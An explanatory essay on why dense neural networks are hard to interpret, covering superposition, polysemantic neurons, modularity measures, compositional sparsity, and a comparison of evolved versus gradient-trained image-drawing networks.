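# Modular, hierarchical representations as an alternative to dense neural networks

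## Dense neural networks and why their insides are hard to read

A modular, hierarchical representation holds knowledge in separate parts and builds larger parts out of smaller ones, much as a computer program calls functions that call other functions. Most current AI systems, including chatbots, are instead dense neural networks. These are long chains of arithmetic in which billions of continuous numbers act together, and nearly every unit of one layer connects to nearly every unit of the next. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, and the procedure finds the numbers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their paper surveys interpretability, the research field that tries to work out, after training, what a network has learned.

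### What a network computes

The basic unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next. A layer is a row of neurons that receive the same inputs. Its activations form a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. Much of what follows is about the directions of these arrows.

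Training sets the weights by gradient descent, starting from random values. It runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. It then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss (w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the step size). This cycle repeats many times. The usual loss does not reward arranging the weights in a way that a person could follow.

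Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position its own list of numbers, the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) describes this stream as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its result back into. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. Feedforward (MLP) layers work at each position separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron in these layers as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. A final matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token. Because every layer adds to the same stream, layers have to use particular directions within it to pass information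 to one another. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out.

### Size

The most obvious obstacle to understanding a dense network is its size. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion weights, has 36 layers of 12,288 feedforward neurons, or 442,368 in total, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a site that catalogues the effects of pushing each neuron alone. Someone who studied each neuron for one minute, eight hours a day, would need about two and a half years and still wouldn't know how the neurons interact.

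Only some of a model's neurons matter on any given token, but in a large model these are still too many to read one by one. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) kept only the most strongly active neurons on each token and measured how many a model needed to hold the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even if each of those neurons had a single clear meaning, a full account of one predicted token in the largest model would have hundreds of thousands of entries, and the entries would have to be grouped into larger parts before anyone could use them.

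### Units that respond to unrelated things

A feature is roughly a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a wheel here". Networks would be easier to read if each neuron represented one feature. Early studies of image networks found some neurons like that, including a car detector that draws on wheel detectors. They also found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic, and most neurons in language models seemed to be of this kind.

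*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed an influential explanation of why dense networks are hard to read. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations.

If a layer has two units and three features, A, B and C, at least some of the features must overlap, because two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. The most even arrangement represents the features as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To store the features present in an input, the network adds their arrows. To read one feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the sum and that feature's arrow, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle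 between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. So when only A is present, reading B gives −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference.

| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readings of A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

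When A is alone, ReLU removes the interference, because the interference is negative. When A and B occur together, the network recovers both at half strength. When all three occur, the arrows cancel, and the layer is in the same state as when no feature is present. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rare. If each one occurs in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 95% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the network recovers those without error. The features are harder for a person to identify by inspecting one unit at a time, because the first unit is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, and the second is 0 for A.

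Elhage and colleagues showed that gradient descent finds such arrangements on its own. They trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial features into five units and then reconstruct them. When the features occurred often, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them by using overlapping directions, but a version without ReLU never did this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two sufficiently rare features share a single dimension, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

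Layers in real networks have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so interference between any two features can be slight. Features that rarely occur together can also share space with little interference. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics as an example.

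Researchers disagree about how often neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that its researchers found the vast majority of neurons to be incoherent mixtures, and later extracted over 30 million features from one mid-sized model. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread its classic evidence. The best-known example, which Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019, was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now holds that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B classified about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) as having one main job, though the percentage depends on what counts as one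 job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company as Cammarata's essay, also found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it seems polysemantic only when its output is ignored. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule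 out a neuron serving unrelated concepts on different occasions.

These results make single feedforward neurons look far more readable than they did in 2023, but they don't do the same for the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, all 442,368 neurons write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects this kind of compression in the stream but not in the neurons.

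### Composition is not superposition

People often attribute the difficulty to "distributed representations", in which knowledge is spread over many units. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, pointed out that the phrase covers two different things, composition and superposition, and illustrated them with coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a network must represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Giving each object its own neuron takes sixteen neurons. Composition takes eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by activating "green" and "square" together. The most extreme form of superposition takes four, numbering the objects in binary so that each has an arbitrary pattern of on and off neurons.

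The compositional code distributes its representation of the green square over several neurons, but it is still easy to read. A reader who has learned what the eight neurons mean can understand all sixteen objects. With ten properties of ten values each, a hundred neurons can describe ten billion objects. In the binary code, no neuron stands for green or for square, so a reader has to learn each pattern separately, and a later layer cannot in general pick out a colour with a simple weighted sum. Spreading a representation over several neurons therefore does not by itself make it hard to read, but superposition does.

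The two also share the same limited capacity. With m on-off neurons, a network can store m features that combine freely, or up to 2^m items that never combine. It can mix the two when only a few features are active at a time, as in the triangle above. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that models place related concepts at meaningful angles to one another, so some of the overlap between directions that looks like interference encodes a relation between concepts.

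### Many arrangements, one output

A third difficulty would remain even in a small network with no superposition. If two units hold two features, one each, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), we can rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The outputs stay exactly the same, but each unit now responds to both features. More generally, Elhage and colleagues point out that applying any invertible matrix M to a representation, and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, gives a model with identical outputs but different internal representations. Because features can stay at right angles even when each unit responds to both, Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlap between feature directions rather than by the behaviour of single neurons.

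ReLU and similar functions remove some of this freedom in feedforward layers, because a rotation does not pass through them unchanged, but much of it remains. Large networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training data, so many different settings fit equally well. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this redundancy: researchers have often removed most of a network's weights with little or no loss of performance, and some neurons duplicate others. Any given neuron may therefore be essential, a duplicate or unnecessary. Testing the output cannot distinguish a tidy arrangement from an untidy one that computes the same function, and gradient descent does not guarantee a tidy one.

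### What would count as an explanation

Researchers who examine the inside of a trained network mostly look for circuits, the sets of units and connections that each carry out one behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Real circuits are harder to separate, and CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field still has no settled way to say where one stops and another begins. Superposition also affects the connections. It produces stray weights that, according to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), are a central obstacle to moving from explaining one example to explaining the model in general.

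The usual way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, which means fixing the output of one part at zero or at its average and seeing what changes. If only one neuron detects dogs, ablating it should make the network worse at recognising dogs. That result would be causal evidence of the neuron's role, which a correlation between its activity and pictures of dogs is not. Finding no change is weaker evidence that a neuron is unused, because when two neurons do the same job, removing either one may change nothing.

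Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model actually performs. An explanation can predict very well without being faithful. In the code with one neuron per coloured shape, for example, a simple classifier can detect "red" by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red objects. A researcher might then wrongly report that the network has a feature for red, when only the classifier groups the red objects together.

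One response is post-hoc interpretability, which develops better tools for studying finished models. The other is intrinsic interpretability, which builds models whose working parts are readable from the start. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by a causal criterion. In an intrinsic design, the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so changing one directly changes the output. Many post-hoc tools explain an approximation of the model, which can be wrong. Ablations and other interventions are more faithful, but each concerns one small component, and the findings are hard to combine into an overview. Intrinsic designs avoid both problems, but earlier ones were less capable because the models that people could read were too simple for language. Gao and colleagues think recent designs have reduced this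 disadvantage.

Two of the best-known post-hoc interpretability teams have adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's group described its turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved its focus from fully decomposing networks to work that could help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey gives the urgency of present safety problems as a main reason, so the change does not prove that full decomposition is impossible, though it leaves fewer people attempting it. Dense layers and gradient descent have produced very capable systems. That success is the best argument for them, but it is little evidence about whether designs that people have not scaled up could be as capable.

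## What a modular, hierarchical representation is

A modular, hierarchical system has five properties. Its parts are separable, so one can fail without damaging the work of the others. It reuses the same part wherever a job recurs. Its parts pass little information to one another. Small parts combine into larger ones. A person can describe it accurately at more than one scale, for instance as a few large functions or as many small instructions. Neural networks often have some of these properties without the others. Well-written computer programs tend to have all five, which makes it easy to mistake them for a single property.

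### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) defines a hierarchy as a system of subsystems, each with subsystems of its own, down to some lowest level that the observer treats as elementary. A book, for example, divides into chapters, sections, paragraphs, sentences and words. A hierarchy in this sense doesn't require one part to give orders to another, as a manager does in a company. Simon observed that links inside a subsystem are usually much stronger than links between subsystems, and called such systems nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them "in only an aggregate way".

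Simon's example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose it has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, all four in a row. The table shows how fast each cubicle warms or cools, in degrees per hour, for each degree of temperature difference between it and another cubicle.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
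|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.05 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.05 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The high rates of heat transfer are all between cubicles in the same room. If the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 16 and 14 degrees, then after three hours the two cubicles in each room are within about a quarter of a degree of each other, while the rooms are still almost nine degrees apart. After four days, all four cubicles are within a tenth of a degree of each other. From the third hour on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures.

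The room average is an example of a narrow interface. The test for one is whether the rest of the system behaves as before when a short summary replaces everything that a part sends out. Parts can do separate jobs without a narrow interface, as when a speech recogniser passes a whole transcript to a translator.

### Scale and coarse-graining

Using one thermometer per room is also an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing fine details with fewer variables that still predict what matters at a larger scale. Text can be coarse-grained several times. Moving from letters to words removes the difference between "colour" and "color". Moving from words to the meanings of sentences removes the difference between "she bought the car from him" and "he sold her the car". At the level of topic, a page becomes "buying a used car", which is enough to predict that the next page is more likely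 to mention insurance than volcanoes. Physicists call a systematic version of this procedure renormalisation.

Not every way of discarding detail works. For example, replacing each block of five letters with its number of vowels shortens the text, but past vowel counts predict the next count poorly, and much less well than the actual letters do.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, turn this contrast into a test. Let X be the detailed state of a system and Z a coarser description computed from X. The coarse description is informationally closed if

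P(future of Z | past of Z) = P(future of Z | past of X)

so that knowing the fine detail doesn't improve predictions of Z. Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, which means that setting the coarse variables is enough to control what happens at the coarse level. Their example is a program that executes c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, and not on what individual electrons in the computer are doing. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across the sciences, reports that the two kinds of closure are equivalent. Real texts and trained networks will rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so in practice a description passes to a degree.

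A system can pass this test, and so have a valid large-scale description, without having separate modules. If Simon's building had no interior walls, its average temperature would still stay constant, so its current value would perfectly predict its later values.

### Separation, reuse and composition

The standard test for separable parts is the double dissociation, which comes from neuroscience. Damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. Both results are necessary, because if only task A suffers, it may just be easier to disrupt than task B.

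Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested small networks for both separation and reuse. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then searched for a mask that kept only the weights needed for one task and set the rest to zero. Comparing the masks for two tasks shows whether the tasks share weights. A network trained to add or multiply the same inputs, as instructed, used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in its middle layers.

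To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues gave networks two sums to compute, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. An efficient solution would contain one adder and send both pairs of numbers through it. Instead the networks learned addition twice, in very separable parts with almost no reuse. After the researchers removed every weight that the first sum needed, a recurrent network (one that processes its input in steps and carries a state from each step to the next) fell to 2% accuracy on the first sum and stayed at 100% on the second. A feedforward network fell to 20% on the first and 94% on the second. Weight sharing between two tasks depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending data to a shared part is hard to learn because the same weights have to do both the sending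 and the computing. The tasks were tiny and artificial, so the result shows that ordinary training can fail to reuse a part, not that it always does. Such duplication is half of what some researchers call a fractured entangled representation. They contrast this with a unified factored representation, which holds each concept once.

Reuse is also different from composition. A network that sent both pairs through one adder would reuse the adder, but it would not combine the two sums into anything larger. The test for composition is whether the network computes intermediate results and then uses them. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) applied this test to small networks that they bred by simulated evolution. The networks had eight yes-or-no inputs and had to learn a three-level function that combines neighbouring pairs of inputs with AND, combines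 those results in pairs with XOR (true if exactly one of the two is true), and combines the last two results with AND. Only the final answer counted towards a network's score. The researchers then looked for each intermediate result, and counted it as present if some neuron or group of neurons in a layer separated its true cases from its false ones across all 256 possible inputs.

Networks selected only for correct answers tended to mix all eight inputs in their first layer. Networks that were also penalized for each connection computed many more of the intermediate results. They were also more modular, as Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) had found in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Mengistu and colleagues then kept the connection penalty but selected against modularity. The new networks were no more modular than those selected for correct answers alone, but they were more hierarchical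 and computed more of the intermediate results. So networks can compose intermediate results without forming clear clusters. Modularity is also possible without hierarchy, as in a set of a thousand unrelated lookup tables, which are perfectly separable.

A single network can also be modular in one respect and not in another. *Break It Down* (2023) used ablation to test whether networks performing tasks that combine two subroutines had a separate subnetwork for each. It reports that one network handled the "contact" subroutine in a small separate subnetwork but spread the "number" subroutine more diffusely.

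### Clusters in the wiring and distinct jobs

Researchers use "modularity" in two senses. A network has structural modularity when its connections form clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between clusters. It has functional modularity when its parts do distinct jobs.

The usual measure of structural modularity is a number called Q. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why simply counting the links between groups would not do: putting every node in one group leaves no links between groups, and tells us nothing. Q instead compares the links inside groups with the number that would fall there by chance:

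Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here m is the number of links, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ is the number of links node i has. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the number of links expected between i and j if links were placed at random, and δ is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Suppose two triangles are joined by one link and each triangle is a group. Six of the seven links (0.857) lie inside a triangle. Each triangle has half of all the link ends, so half of the links would be expected to lie inside a triangle by chance, and Q = 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. If all six nodes are in one group, Q falls to zero. With two equal groups, Q cannot exceed 0.5.

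A high Q does not guarantee that the clusters do different jobs. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a network from two modules of 25 neurons, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether the two were both odd, both even or mixed. Each module therefore needed only one bit of information from the other, namely whether the other's digit was odd. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. For this design, Q = (1 − p)/[2(1 + p)]. They measured specialisation by training a small classifier to read each digit from each module, by ablating modules, and by checking which digit a module's activity followed.

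By all three measures, the modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. In an earlier version of the study with 100 neurons per module, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), two of the three measures did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49. At that point, only 1% of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the modules remain, but that is still 100 connections for a message that needs one bit. The spare connections let each module learn about the other's digit, and nothing in the training discourages this.

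Béna and Goodman also found that the wiring was only one of several influences on specialisation. The modules specialised more when each had its own input and when neurons were scarce. They specialised less when the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one digit then reveals a lot about the other. This is a toy network, but it's enough to show that a diagram of clusters, from a brain or a trained model, is weak evidence of what each cluster does.

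### The choice of basis

Functional modularity can also exist without being visible in the wiring or the individual neurons. It may be visible only in a different basis, which is the set of directions used to describe a layer's activations. The obvious basis has one direction per neuron, but others are possible. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron mixes both features, but each rotated direction carries only one.

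Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for separate parts at three levels. The first only sorts neurons into groups, the second allows rotations of the activations, and the third allows any invertible linear map that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others. At each level, they ablate the candidate parts to test for a double dissociation.

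They applied this to recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, comparing a task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, and ablating groups of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.59. In networks with tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, only 30% specialised and the score was 0.00. A rotation raised the tanh network's score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47, although an earlier study had concluded that networks like these lacked modular structure.

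Saha and colleagues ran the ablations on data that they had not used to find the directions. This matters because more freedom to choose directions makes it easier to find an apparent separation by luck. Their evidence from language models is weaker. They separated grammar from meaning and checked whether sentences that were close together in the "meaning" directions were paraphrases of one another. This shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the model processes them separately.

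A claim that a network is or isn't modular is incomplete unless it specifies a basis. The basis also affects how easy the parts are to inspect. If the parts line up with neurons, an inspector can find them by looking at neurons and switch them off one by one. Otherwise, the inspector has to find the directions they lie along first, and may need to know in advance which tasks to separate.

### Compositional sparsity

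Hierarchy also has a mathematical definition, which applies to the function a network computes rather than to its wiring or activations. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calls a function of n inputs compositionally sparse if a directed acyclic graph of finite depth can compute it, where each node takes at most k inputs and k stays fixed as n grows. A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Here, each node computes a small function and passes the result forward.

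Suppose a function takes 32 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. A lookup table that makes no assumptions about the function needs an entry for every combination of inputs, which is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Now suppose a binary tree of nodes can compute the function. Sixteen nodes each take two of the inputs, eight nodes each combine two of those results, and layers of four, two and one nodes do the same. Each of the 31 nodes has two yes-or-no inputs and needs a table of four entries, so the whole tree needs 31 × 4 = 124. For example, a tree with XOR at every node checks whether the number of yeses is odd.

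The saving is similar for functions of continuous numbers. The number of parameters needed to approximate a general function of n inputs to within an error ε grows as ε^(−n/s), where s measures how smooth the function is. For a compositionally sparse function, the number grows as ε^(−k/s) if the function is approximated by a deep network whose connections follow the function's graph. With 1,000 inputs, s = 1 and an error of 0.1, the general formula gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters. A tree of two-input functions needs about 100 for each of its 999 nodes, or roughly 100,000. These formulas leave out constant factors, but the gap is too large for those to close. Poggio's *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) adds that the saving requires depth, because for some functions a shallow network needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number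 of inputs.

However, very few functions decompose like this. With eight inputs, a binary tree has seven nodes and 28 table entries, so it can compute at most 2²⁸ functions, or about 268 million. There are 2²⁵⁶ yes-or-no functions of eight inputs, so the tree can compute fewer than one in 10⁶⁸ of them. Rearranging the inputs hardly helps, because there are only 315 ways to pair them up in such a tree.

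Even some simple functions don't fit, such as a vote that passes if at least five of eight people say yes. Any two voters can give zero, one or two yeses, and the result can depend on how many. A node that outputs only yes or no can't distinguish three possibilities, so no tree of this kind can compute the vote. A tree can compute it if each node can pass on a count, but this requires a wider interface. Allowing one node to feed several later ones, as the general definition does, also solves the problem.

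### Whether the world has this structure

If almost no functions decompose, a modular system can only work well when the functions people care about are among the exceptions. Simon's story about two watchmakers gives a reason to expect this. Tempus and Hora each make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart completely. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then combines ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so an interruption undoes the assembly of only a few parts. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of an interruption each time either adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora (an exact calculation gives about 2,000). The same problem arises in evolution, so most complex things that exist will have grown out of stable smaller things.

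Simon also proposed an "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. For example, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall averages. But Simon thought this could be an illusion, because complex systems that aren't hierarchical might be too hard for us to understand, or even to notice. The complex systems we know about would then be a biased sample.

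The evidence is more direct for language, which is what most large models learn from. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide each of 925 stories into a few coherent chunks, then keep dividing the chunks until it reached single tokens. Every story produced a tree at least seven levels deep. They compared these trees with a mathematical model that splits texts at random into at most four pieces at a time. The uncertainty in the shape of the random trees was about 2.5 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), almost the same as a language model's uncertainty about the next token of the stories, which was 2.56. The best-fitting number of branches rose from two or three for children's stories to six for modern poetry, which is harder to predict.

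Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that hierarchy accounts for much of the predictability of text. The agreement is striking, but the random model matches the sizes of the chunks without using any meaning, and repeatedly dividing text will produce a tree from almost anything. I would be more persuaded if the chunks matched boundaries that the procedure was not given. There is some evidence that they do, since the chunks preserved many more grammatical clauses than random splits did.

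The most general argument comes from computer science. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove that every function a computer can compute efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, is compositionally sparse. They unroll the computation into a circuit of simple logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs, and treat every gate as a node. Poggio concludes that, because AI systems run on computers, whatever an AI model computes must be compositionally sparse, even if the trained network does not show it. He is less sure about brains, where emotions and bodily drives may depend on processes too tightly coupled to break up efficiently.

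The theorem is too general to be much help to someone who wants a readable system. A neuron with 4,096 inputs computes a long sum, which is a chain of two-input additions, so a dense network is already a graph of tiny functions. The graph has billions of nodes, none of which has to correspond to a concept. Similarly, Nina, an interpretability researcher, writes on the forum LessWrong that compiled or minified code does the same thing as the original program but is much harder to read than code with sensible names, reusable functions and a few layers of abstraction.

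Training may not find a compact graph even when one exists. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result from cryptography that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most cryptographers believe, then there are small circuits that no efficient method can learn from examples of inputs and outputs alone. Learning becomes much easier when the training data include the intermediate results, as a worked solution does. Poggio adds that gradient descent often needs a dense, overparameterised network to find a sparse solution. A function may also have many sparse decompositions, and Danhofer and colleagues say it is an open question which one a network will learn and whether anyone can control the choice.

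## Two networks with the same output and different internal order

If a function can be decomposed in many ways, two networks can give the same output for every input and still have little in common inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. People bred the first on a website over many generations, and the second learned to copy the finished picture by gradient descent. The optimism in the title is the belief that a network's internal representations improve along with its performance. Kumar and colleagues think much of the field holds this belief without stating it, and they offer the two networks as a reason to doubt it.

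### A network that draws one picture

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that computes a pixel's colour from its position. Its main inputs are the coordinates x and y, which run from −1 to 1, and the pixel's distance from the centre. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel draws the picture.

The neurons of a CPPN use different functions, several of which produce regular patterns. A neuron that computes the sine of a multiple of x produces stripes. A neuron that computes the bell curve 2e^(−x²) − 1 gives 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so the left half of its pattern mirrors the right. If a later neuron receives only mirror-symmetric patterns, its own pattern is symmetric too. A network like this can specify an eye socket once and draw it on both sides.

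CPPNs are unusually easy to inspect. Every hidden neuron has one activation for each pixel, so a researcher can display its responses to all possible inputs as a single image and watch the skull take shape from layer to layer. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare the finished picture to a language model's outputs for every possible prompt, not to one picture from an image generator.

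### How people bred the skull

On the website, called Picbreeder, each visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation. The software made the new pictures by combining the parents' networks, if there were several, and randomly changing the result. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. The software used an algorithm called NEAT, which begins with very small networks and changes their weights, occasionally adding a neuron or a connection.

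Nobody set an overall target, so if an egg began to look like a teapot, the visitor could switch to breeding teapots. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th iterations, later developed something like a face, and only then looked like a skull. The eyes and mouth therefore came from changes to a network that was already symmetric.

The evolved network was an irregular graph in which some connections skipped several layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave this graph random weights and trained it to draw the skull, training got stuck in all three attempts. They therefore converted it into an ordinary layered network by sorting the neurons into layers and, wherever a connection skipped ahead, inserting neurons that pass the value along unchanged. The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the original. This proves that the layered architecture can represent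 the evolved solution, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason if gradient descent arrives at a different one.

The researchers then gave the layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in a 256 × 256 version of the skull. Its image looks identical to the original.

The evolved network's hidden neurons show only 24 distinct patterns, because many of them just carry an earlier pattern forward. Symmetry appears early and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output seems to represent the two sides as symmetric. Its neurons show irregular, finely detailed patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull. These combine into a clean picture only at the end. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for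 two other Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple, and networks that used only ReLU were also disorganised.

### What happens when one weight changes

The researchers used weight sweeps to test how each network responds to change, varying one weight over a range of values while keeping the others fixed and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit. Sweeping the trained skull's weights distorts the whole image and nearly always breaks its symmetry. In the trained apple, even a weight that mainly changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem.

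Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's condition a fractured entangled representation (FER). It is fractured because it uses separate machinery for what is really one thing, such as the two halves of a symmetric face. It is entangled because unrelated pieces interfere with each other, as when changing a person's hair colour also alters the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which holds each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. The researchers present a perfect UFR as an ideal that networks may never reach. They compare FER to a program full of copied and pasted code, and UFR to one that defines each function once and calls it wherever needed.

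Fracture and entanglement can occur separately. Csordás and colleagues found networks that were fractured, with two copies of addition, but hardly entangled, since removing one copy left the other almost intact. Superposition can entangle features without fracturing them. When three features share two units, they overlap and interfere, but the layer stores each only once. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry, but it arose in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues simply because they had more features than units.

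*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still differ under intervention. A weight sweep can expose such a difference. Kumar and colleagues expect the difference to matter most for later learning, because learning consists of changing weights. If most small changes wreck the skull, a network will have trouble turning it into a new face. The sweeps make this plausible, but they do not test learning.

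### Whether the comparison is fair

Kumar and colleagues say they chose the published sweeps to show each method at its best while remaining typical of most sweeps, and they released the complete set so that others can check. The three pictures are also a tiny sample of the thousands that people bred. But an earlier, broader study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found that separate control of features was common in Picbreeder networks, so the skull is probably not a rare exception.

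A more serious problem is that sweeping a weight closely resembles the mutation Picbreeder used to make each new generation. Visitors chose among mutated offspring, so selection favoured networks whose pictures stayed coherent after mutation, whereas the trained network only had to match the pixels. The evolved network's better result on this test is therefore hardly surprising, though its advantage is still real for someone who wants to edit the network.

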